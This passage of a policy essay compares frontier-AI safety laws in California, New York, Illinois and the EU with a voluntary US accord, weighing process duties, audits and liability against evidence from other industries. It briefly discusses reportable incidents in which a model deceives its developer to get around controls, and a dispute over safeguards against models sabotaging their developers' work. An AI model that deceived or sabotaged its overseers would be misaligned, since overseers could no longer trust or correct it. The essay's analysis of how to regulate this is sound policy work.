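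Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to an editor's note to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). In his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, their report strongly emphasised transparency and reporting, which may have encouraged Wiener to propose a new bill focused on them. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto.

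SB 53 replaced the duty of care with a duty to publish. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it manages risks from models its own staff use. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of the ten.

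When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The attorney general can sue it for failing to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

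Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model substantially helps someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen, and that its safeguards stop only half of the attempts. Under SB 1047, a court could have found the risk unreasonable and the release unlawful. Under SB 53, the developer may release the model if the developer's framework allows it and the developer publishes an honest summary of the results. The developer breaks the law if the framework promised stronger safeguards or the summary conceals the results.

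SB 1047 was close to a rule to "drive safely", while SB 53 is like requiring each driver to publish a speed limit of her own choosing and keep to it. The attorney general can prove a breach by comparing a developer's conduct with its published framework, but a developer with a demanding framework has more ways to break the law than one that promises very little. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that transparency would not be enough and that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the Act does not make that care a legal duty.

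The bill also became milder as it moved through the legislature. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals included third-party audits and a "kill switch". According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and made the assessments of internal models confidential.

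### New York: from a ban on dangerous releases to a ban on unregistered ones

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The version in the AGORA database of AI laws, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by an AI system doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike SB 1047, the Act allowed these penalties even if nobody had been hurt and no threat was imminent.

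Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) labels this ban "strict liability". The label partly fits, because the developer's good intentions would have been no defence. But a court cannot decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering what the developer could have done to reduce it, so fault still matters.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amending bill, S8828, on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). It replaced the original provisions with a text modelled on SB 53. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

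Under the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026), "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. The bill does not ban dangerous releases. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact people, and a company that fails to file it owes $1,000 a day. An official can check in minutes whether a company has filed, which nobody could do for unreasonable risk, but the filing is almost unrelated to whether the model is dangerous.

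Hochul's objection had some merit, since a developer could not have known in advance what level of risk a court would tolerate. But the legislature could have replaced the ban with something more specific, by listing required tests or telling an agency to write standards. Instead, it required developers to describe their own methods, and it cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

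New York's text is still stronger than California's in places. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting and publication requirements. New York also broadened its definition of catastrophic risk in one respect. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the original Act excluded harm inflicted by another person unless it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer was a "substantial factor" in it. Now the developer need only have materially contributed to the harm. This change widens what a framework has to cover but creates no liability for the harm itself.

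Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored S8828, has since proposed restoring a substantive standard. His S10456 would require the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would decide what counts as unreasonable, and the bill would give developers the specificity that Hochul found missing. The bill was introduced in May 2026 and is in committee, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026).

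### Which incidents a developer must report

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both required developers to report certain events within 72 hours if the events showed an increased risk of critical harm. These included theft of model weights and a model acting on its own initiative. Developers had to report them even if no one had been hurt.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover far fewer incidents. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The main incident that counts without such harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent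 risk of death or serious injury.

Neither law would clearly require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a frontier model's weights, if nobody was injured, or that AI agents had broken into another company's systems, if they hadn't deceived their developer. A narrow definition of a reportable incident spares officials the flood of trivial reports that banks file, but it can also exclude serious incidents such as the theft of a frontier model.

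*The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill published on Representative Lori Trahan's website, shows that a small change in wording would close the gap. It uses nearly the same list but omits the words about death and injury, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control would qualify.

### Illinois adds an auditor

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026, and it became law that summer. Law firms describe it as similar to the California and New York laws, with one large addition. Each large frontier developer must hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" every year (Act quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). This requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

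The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. According to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Carahsoft lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as in New York.

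Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. That is right about the processes, since an auditor could find that a developer skipped a test its framework required or let a product manager overrule the safety team. But if the framework is weak and the company follows it, the auditor should find no violations. Much of what an AI auditor checks will be the developer's own promises, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against standards that someone else wrote. Under SB 1047, the auditor would also have assessed whether the developer took reasonable care.

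Without audits, attorneys general have to rely mostly on what companies publish and what employees tell them. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. According to Wilson Sonsini, these employees can sue over retaliation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. An early draft on the New York State Senate website included whistleblower protection and annual audits, but legislators removed them before the act first passed.

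As introduced in 2025, California Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers who obtained it would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, from the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and let members of the public report auditors' misconduct. The state could easily check whether an auditor had enrolled, but enrolment would only have established who the auditor was.

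### The European Union: a duty to mitigate risk

The EU's AI Act comes closer than SB 53 to regulating the risk itself. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant to capture the most capable models, must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act sets no limit on how much risk may remain. But because the Act itself, not the company's own framework, imposes the duty to mitigate, the European Commission can argue that a developer followed its framework and still did too little.

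The Commission can also act before any harm occurs. Its AI Office may evaluate a model, and the Commission may then require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act give no official a comparable power.

In July 2025, independent experts completed a code of practice that turns the statutory duties into a procedure. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter writes a framework, defines levels of risk, and decides in advance which it would accept. It assesses each model against those criteria, proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable, and normally sends its reasoning to the AI Office before release. It must also report any serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if no one is injured. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only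 this chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

In practice, the code still relies on the developer's judgement of acceptable risk, and a regulator who disagrees will also struggle to measure that risk. The main difference from California is that the regulator sees the developer's reasoning and has the legal power to reject it.

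Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later.

### Washington: a voluntary accord

Congress has not enacted a comparable law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce these process duties because the accord has no legal force and carries no penalty.

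State law could give such promises some indirect force. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company falsely announced that it had set up the accord's controls, California's attorney general could argue that the announcement broke state law. A company that openly abandoned the accord would not face that claim.

For incident reporting, California and New York may also each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as their own rules, and developers can then choose to follow it instead. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates the state law. A federal guidance document that is not legally binding on its own could therefore become enforceable under state law.

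### Who the laws cover

Most of these laws start with a compute threshold. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk.

Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training it took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The EU only presumes that a model above its threshold qualifies, and a developer can argue that its model is not dangerous enough, which it cannot do under the American thresholds. The Commission can also designate a model that falls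 below the EU threshold.

California and New York then limit the framework duties to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford compliance staff, but not whether its models are dangerous. A well-funded start-up could spend $2 billion training a model, sell nothing, and have no framework duties. The original RAISE Act would have covered that start-up, because it applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the amendment replaced this spending test with the revenue test.

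Smaller frontier developers have some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents and publishing basic facts about new models. But the penalty sections of both laws cover only large frontier developers, so neither law imposes a civil penalty on smaller ones that ignore those duties.

The amendment also dropped a clause on distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. The original Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing power for the distillation cost more than $5 million, even if the model's training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Without the clause, a small model with abilities similar to a frontier model's can fall outside the definition.

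SB 53 has the weakness Newsom criticised in SB 1047, since it uses the same computing threshold and its revenue test excludes even more companies. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require further legislation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are good criteria for a compliance rule, but they do not cover how well the threshold reflects danger, which matters more as developers learn to get better results from less computing power.

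### The laws side by side

| Law | What it enforces | Type of substitute | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Reasonable care, no release at unreasonable risk, protocol, audits | Backward-looking penalty with process duties | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent threat | Vetoed 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | No release at unreasonable risk, protocol, incident reports | Direct limit on risk, with process duties | $10m, then $30m | Replaced March 2026 |
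| California SB 53 | Publishing and following a framework, incident reports, honest statements | Process duty with compliance rules | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same duties as SB 53, plus registration | Process duty with compliance rules | $1m, then $3m; $1,000 a day for not registering | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties to SB 53, plus annual audits | Process duty with compliance rules | $1m, then $3m | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
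| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Testing, risk mitigation, security, incident reports | Process duty with compliance rules | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Process duty, voluntary | None | Signed September 2026 |

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that files a report late can owe up to $1 million even if nobody was in danger. SB 1047 would have penalised only violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The switch to process duties made small breaches easier to punish, but it also removed the rule against the most serious breach.

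### Anthropic's change to its own policy

Anthropic made a comparable change to its self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which set out safeguards for increasingly capable models. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing training or withholding a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The publications Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set public goals for improving safeguards, and on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models.

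When Anthropic announced the change, it said its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. A model might score too high to rule out the danger but not high enough to prove it. Anthropic also argued that governments had been slower to regulate than it had hoped, and that no company could achieve the strongest security measures alone. It added that if it paused while others continued, developers with weaker safeguards might set the pace of AI development.

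Only the first of these reasons is about measurement. Even with a perfect test of danger, Anthropic would still have worried about its competitors. But a legislature can require every developer that sells in its market to stop at the same point. Competition is therefore a much weaker reason for replacing SB 1047 with SB 53, although developers based elsewhere could still move ahead.

The change to the policy may not have changed what California can enforce, because Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. But SB 53 would let Anthropic weaken that framework too. A developer can remove a commitment at any time, as long as the framework still covers the ten subjects and the developer publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

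## Does enforcing process make firms safer?

In industries where researchers can count injuries or measure pollution, process duties have generally made firms somewhat safer. The clearest gains came where someone checked what a firm did as well as what it had written down. Studies of these industries can't be repeated for AI catastrophes, so their value for AI law depends on why the duties worked and whether they would work for AI developers for the same reasons.

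### Why planning might help

The main argument for process duties is Coglianese and Lazer's point that firms know their own hazards better than any official does. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, give the example of university and industrial research laboratories, which run many different experiments and produce many kinds of chemical waste. To prescribe equipment for all of them, a regulator would need a huge amount of detailed, constantly changing information that the people who run each laboratory already have.

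Planning may also draw managers' attention to hazards they had overlooked. A 1986 law made American firms publish their toxic releases, and some managers were shocked to find their companies at or near the top of the list of polluters. Their firms then set goals and trained staff. A written plan also gives the regulator evidence. If a developer ignores a danger listed in its own plan, its managers cannot plausibly claim that nobody foresaw it.

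AI developers know more about their models than officials do, but Reed and colleagues argue that no company in the AI supply chain knows enough. A developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how customers will use it, and a bank that uses the model may not know how it fails. Some risks appear only when products from several companies interact. Reed and colleagues therefore want to regulate more of the supply chain. Their research was funded by Microsoft, which has an interest in how regulation divides duties among these companies.

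### Pollution plans in 14 states

The most direct test of a process duty comes from laws that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s to control toxic chemicals. Each plant had to review its production process and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time, some covered by these laws and some not. The covered plants cut the total weight of their toxic releases more than the others did. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means creating less waste instead of treating it afterwards.

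*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper on nearly 6,500 facilities, estimates that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced annual releases by 11% to 15%.

These results are encouraging because the duties were so light. Massachusetts, for example, did not require firms to follow their plans. But the states chose whether to adopt the laws, and those worried enough about pollution to pass one may also have put pressure on their factories in other ways. Total weight also counts a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen.

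The plants also reported their own releases. A second Brandeis paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, points out that closer monitoring could make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A fall in reported pollution is therefore weaker evidence than a fall someone else measured.

Planning alone is also likely to achieve less in AI, because a developer has much less reason than a factory to act on what it finds unless someone forces it to. A factory that finds a way to use less of a chemical may save money by buying less of it, which managers would want anyway. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability may have to delay a profitable product.

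### Inspections chosen at random

California's workplace safety agency picks some of the workplaces it inspects at random, which lets researchers separate the effect of an inspection from the reasons for choosing a workplace. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The 95% confidence intervals, converted from the paper's log-scale estimates, are about 2% to 16% for injury rates and 8% to 40% for costs.

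The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs, sales or creditworthiness, or were more likely to close. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

This is strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries, but inspectors look for unguarded machines as well as missing procedures. The study therefore does not show how much of the benefit came from enforcing process duties.

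California requires employers to have an injury and illness prevention programme, under which they train workers, find and fix hazards, and investigate the causes of injuries. John Mendeloff, lead author of a RAND Corporation study of this requirement, told EHS Today that its safety effects were "real, but not very large" (*Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA’s I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries*). He thought this was mainly because inspectors often read the employer's written document and went no further. In about two-thirds of the inspections that found a breach of the programme rules, the only programme rule inspectors cited was the general one.

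Results were better where inspectors checked whether firms had carried out their written safety programs. When inspectors found that a firm had failed to do something specific, such as train its workers, its injury rate fell by at least 20% over the next two years, according to Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers*. Some of that fall may have had other causes, since the firms weren't chosen at random and an inspection often follows an unusually bad year. Even so, the contrast is a warning for California's AI law, because an official who only checks that a developer has published a complete safety framework is doing the same thing as an inspector who only checked a firm's written program.

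### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit since 1996. Under the ordinary system, the factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures its pollution and reports to the state regulator. Auditors need technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, an audit firm may not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Yet before the experiment described below, factories and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements. Some auditors were presumably making the measurements up.

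Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. Their experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, of which 233 entered the new system, according to the evaluation organisation 3ie. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
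- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee that covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the repeat readings showed that their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below it, where they would presumably attract less suspicion than very low ones. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The false reports therefore came mainly from the incentives, not from a few dishonest auditors.

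Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the normal variation in readings. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for large breaches. The experiment thus tested every step that a process duty relies on, from better audits to less pollution.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. A legislature that copied only the central payment might not get the same result. Requiring regular changes of auditor looks weak by itself. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported this rule for companies' financial auditors, but Gujarat already had such a rule for factories when its auditors were filing false reports.

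Illinois bars an AI auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, but the developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the developer. Illinois could remove that reason by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers.

Repeating the measurements would be harder for AI audits. Pollution from a chimney has a true value that a second technician can measure, and a second AI auditor could likewise rerun a safety test or check who had access to a model's weights. But two competent auditors might disagree about whether the test was demanding enough. There are also so few frontier developers that rechecking a random fifth of their audits could miss some companies for years, so it would be better to repeat part of every audit.

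### Compliance for show

Even without outright fraud, a firm can follow a procedure that protects nobody. In her article on cosmetic compliance, Kimberly Krawiec explained that such procedures spread because the lawyers and consultants who sell compliance programmes benefit when courts and companies believe the programmes work, whether or not they reduce wrongdoing.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work because they cannot examine the work directly. The organisation then arranges its records so that an auditor can follow them, which takes staff time and may not improve the work. Power complained that governments kept extending audits to new fields with little evidence that audits achieved their purpose.

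Research on environmental management systems, which companies use to set goals, train staff and audit their own progress, has produced mixed results. Coglianese and Nash describe one study which found that British facilities with such systems kept better records and trained more workers than similar facilities without them, but had just as many accidents and enforcement actions. A study of car assembly plants also found no environmental benefit. Most of the other research that Coglianese and Nash review, however, links these systems to lower pollution or better compliance with the law.

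Cause is hard to establish even in the favourable studies, because many firms adopt these systems voluntarily. The timber company Louisiana-Pacific introduced one after the government sued it over illegal air pollution, and its performance then improved. Coglianese and Nash point out that the lawsuit may have caused both the new system and the improvement. If the improvement depends on managers' commitment, a law that requires the system may not produce that commitment.

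A test result can also mislead without anyone lying. In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, one configuration's reported accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0% after the questions on which the eight configurations disagreed were discarded, although no answer had changed. A developer might have a sensible reason to exclude ambiguous cases from a safety test, but an auditor who saw only the final figure would still think the model was better than it was.

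### Whether the required steps reduce the harm

Stricter enforcement of a procedure improves safety only if the procedure addresses the danger. Suppose a required safeguard would stop 40% of attacks on the models it protects, but developers apply it properly to only half of their models. If attackers target all the models equally, the safeguard stops 20% of attacks. Perfect enforcement would double that to 40%, but it would have no effect if the safeguard did not stop any attacks. This may explain why reliably punishing people who broke their probation conditions did not reduce arrests overall in the large HOPE experiment.

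Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, thinks AI laws make this mistake and warns that the result could be "regulatory theater". He criticises an early version of New York's RAISE Act, arguing that the real danger from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons comes from access to the materials, not from AI models. He also says that training models to behave well prevents accidents better than it stops determined attackers, and that developers now rely more on external filters and monitoring.

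His point about materials is too strong, because an attacker who has them still needs to know how to use them. His point about filters is more useful, but it only counts against a law that requires one particular method. A process duty to choose and test a method lets a developer replace a weak safeguard with a better one. Somebody still has to show that the safeguards work, though, which is only partly possible for rare catastrophes.

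### Do AI developers keep their promises?

State legislatures have chosen process duties for AI without waiting for such evidence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws. Researchers can already ask whether developers keep the commitments in these frameworks and whether those commitments are worth keeping.

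Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) addressed the first in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They graded the public disclosures of 16 companies against a rubric based on eight commitments that companies had made to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Those zeros are hard to interpret because a company may have good security but prefer not to describe it. The study therefore measures how much companies let outsiders verify, which sets an upper limit on what a regulator could learn from public documents alone.

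The second question is about what the frameworks contain. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can be disastrous. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would have scored 52%. Hardly any company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or specified which capabilities would make it pause development.

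The two sets of scores measure different things and can diverge. A company that breaks several promises in an ambitious framework may still be safer than one that keeps the easy promises in a vague framework.

Some broken promises are easy to identify. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google signed international commitments that included public reporting on its models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. Outsiders could check the publication date much more easily than the rigour of the testing.

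### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and as a precaution treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. The group said that the framework required extra safeguards to stop any model at that level from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

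OpenAI denied this. It said its framework was ambiguously worded, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It told *Fortune* that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, that its internal experts agreed, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

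The office of California's attorney general told *Fortune* that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The case shows how enforcing a process duty can raise the measurement problem the duty was meant to avoid. The attorney general could prove that OpenAI had released the model without applying the safeguards. But if a court accepted OpenAI's interpretation of the framework, it would also have to decide whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy, using tests that OpenAI itself considered incomplete. A court could instead hold companies to the ordinary meaning of what they publish. That would encourage clearer drafting but add to the incentive SB 53 already gives companies to promise little.

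### Who checks the frameworks?

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex arose in roughly this way, and outsiders could make it because OpenAI had published the relevant facts. They are much less likely to find out that a company skipped a test if the company never mentioned it.

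GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law more favourably, as a way of trusting developers to manage risk while government bodies verify what they say. But when the report appeared in November 2026, more than ten months after SB 53 took effect, much of this verification was still only planned. The report described basic matters that California had yet to decide, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports, and said the state needed to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

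The European Commission has stronger tools. As a first step, it can ask a developer for documents and information without accusing it of wrongdoing, and it can fine a developer that refuses or gives a misleading answer. How useful the answers are depends on whether officials check them against evidence the developer did not produce, such as the results of their own tests. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, so by late 2026 it had had little time to build a case.

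Counting penalties would not show whether either law was working, because a regulator that fines nobody may be supervising careful companies or may not be checking. From 2027, California must publish annual summaries of the incidents and whistleblower complaints it receives, but those totals will also depend on how willing people are to report. The Gujarat experiment suggests a better measure. Officials could choose some of a developer's safety claims at random, repeat the tests behind them, and publish how often the claims were wrong.

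### Would automated compliance change the balance?

AI may soon do much of the work that process duties require. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run safety tests, look for security flaws, monitor for incidents, and write reports for regulators. Compliance would then cost less, so a legislature could require more of it without slowing developers down as much.

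The paper's main proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a duty until software can do most of the work cheaply. Its example is a ban on exporting models that would substantially help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The ban would begin only once a tool could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%. The figures are illustrative, but a false negative rate that low would be very hard to demonstrate. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 models already known to be dangerous, and the tool would have to catch them all. A strict trigger might therefore never be met, or be met only after many dangerous models existed. The paper acknowledges the general risk that dangerous capabilities could arrive before the tools for compliance do.

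Cost is also a weaker objection to the present AI laws than to most regulation. Rinehart used several language models to estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with an early version of the RAISE bill, and the estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 for the first year. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. These estimates are very rough. The large costs of safety come from delaying a release or keeping a model from some customers, and software cannot remove them. The paper gives the example of a compulsory six-month wait before a developer may distribute a model's weights.

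Automation could also make cosmetic compliance easier. A detailed, well-organised framework is now some evidence that people at the company have thought about its risks, but it will be much weaker evidence if a language model can produce one in minutes. The paper suggests that regulators might inspect a firm less often, or presume that it has complied, if it uses approved compliance software properly. The proposal excludes firms that mislead the software, but someone would have to catch them, and the firm would usually control the information the software receives.

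The regulator may benefit more. Repeat testing is expensive when experts do it by hand, and cheap automated tests would let an agency recheck many more of a developer's claims. The agency would need to choose the model for these tests carefully. On 191 of the 1,199 questions in Yorke's experiment, all eight configurations of GPT-4o gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. If a developer and its regulator relied on the same model, they could agree with each other and both be wrong, so the agency would still need people to check a random sample of the results.

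## Can penalties after harm take the place of measuring safety?

Liability for harm seems to make most of this checking unnecessary. After an accident, a court has to establish what happened, what caused it and how much it cost, but not whether its probability was one in a thousand or one in a million. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide whether the developer took enough care. Developers would choose their own precautions, knowing that they would pay if those precautions failed.

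This arrangement prevents harm only if a developer expects to pay and has the money. For catastrophes, both assumptions are doubtful.

### How the threat of a penalty deters

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that offenders compare what they gain from an offence with what they expect to lose. In the simplest version, the expected penalty is *pf*, where *p* is the probability of a sanction and *f* is its size. A company that gains *g* by causing a harm will go ahead if *g* exceeds *pf*. To make the company take account of the whole harm *h*, a court has to set *f* = *h*/*p*. If each harm costs $10 million and victims win damages only one time in four, the damages have to be $40 million.

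Becker pointed out that catching offenders is expensive and collecting a fine is cheap, so in theory a state can deter people at the lowest cost with rare but very large fines. But the criminologist Daniel Nagin, reviewing research on ordinary crime in 2013, concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Companies probably calculate more carefully than burglars do, but a fine can't take more than a company owns.

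### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell set out when a legislature should rely on liability and when on regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared them on four conditions:

- Who knows more about the risk. If companies understand their own hazards better than officials do, liability lets them use that knowledge.
- Whether the company can pay. A company has no financial reason to prevent the part of a harm that exceeds its assets.
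- The chance of escaping suit. Victims may never sue if the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or has several possible causes.
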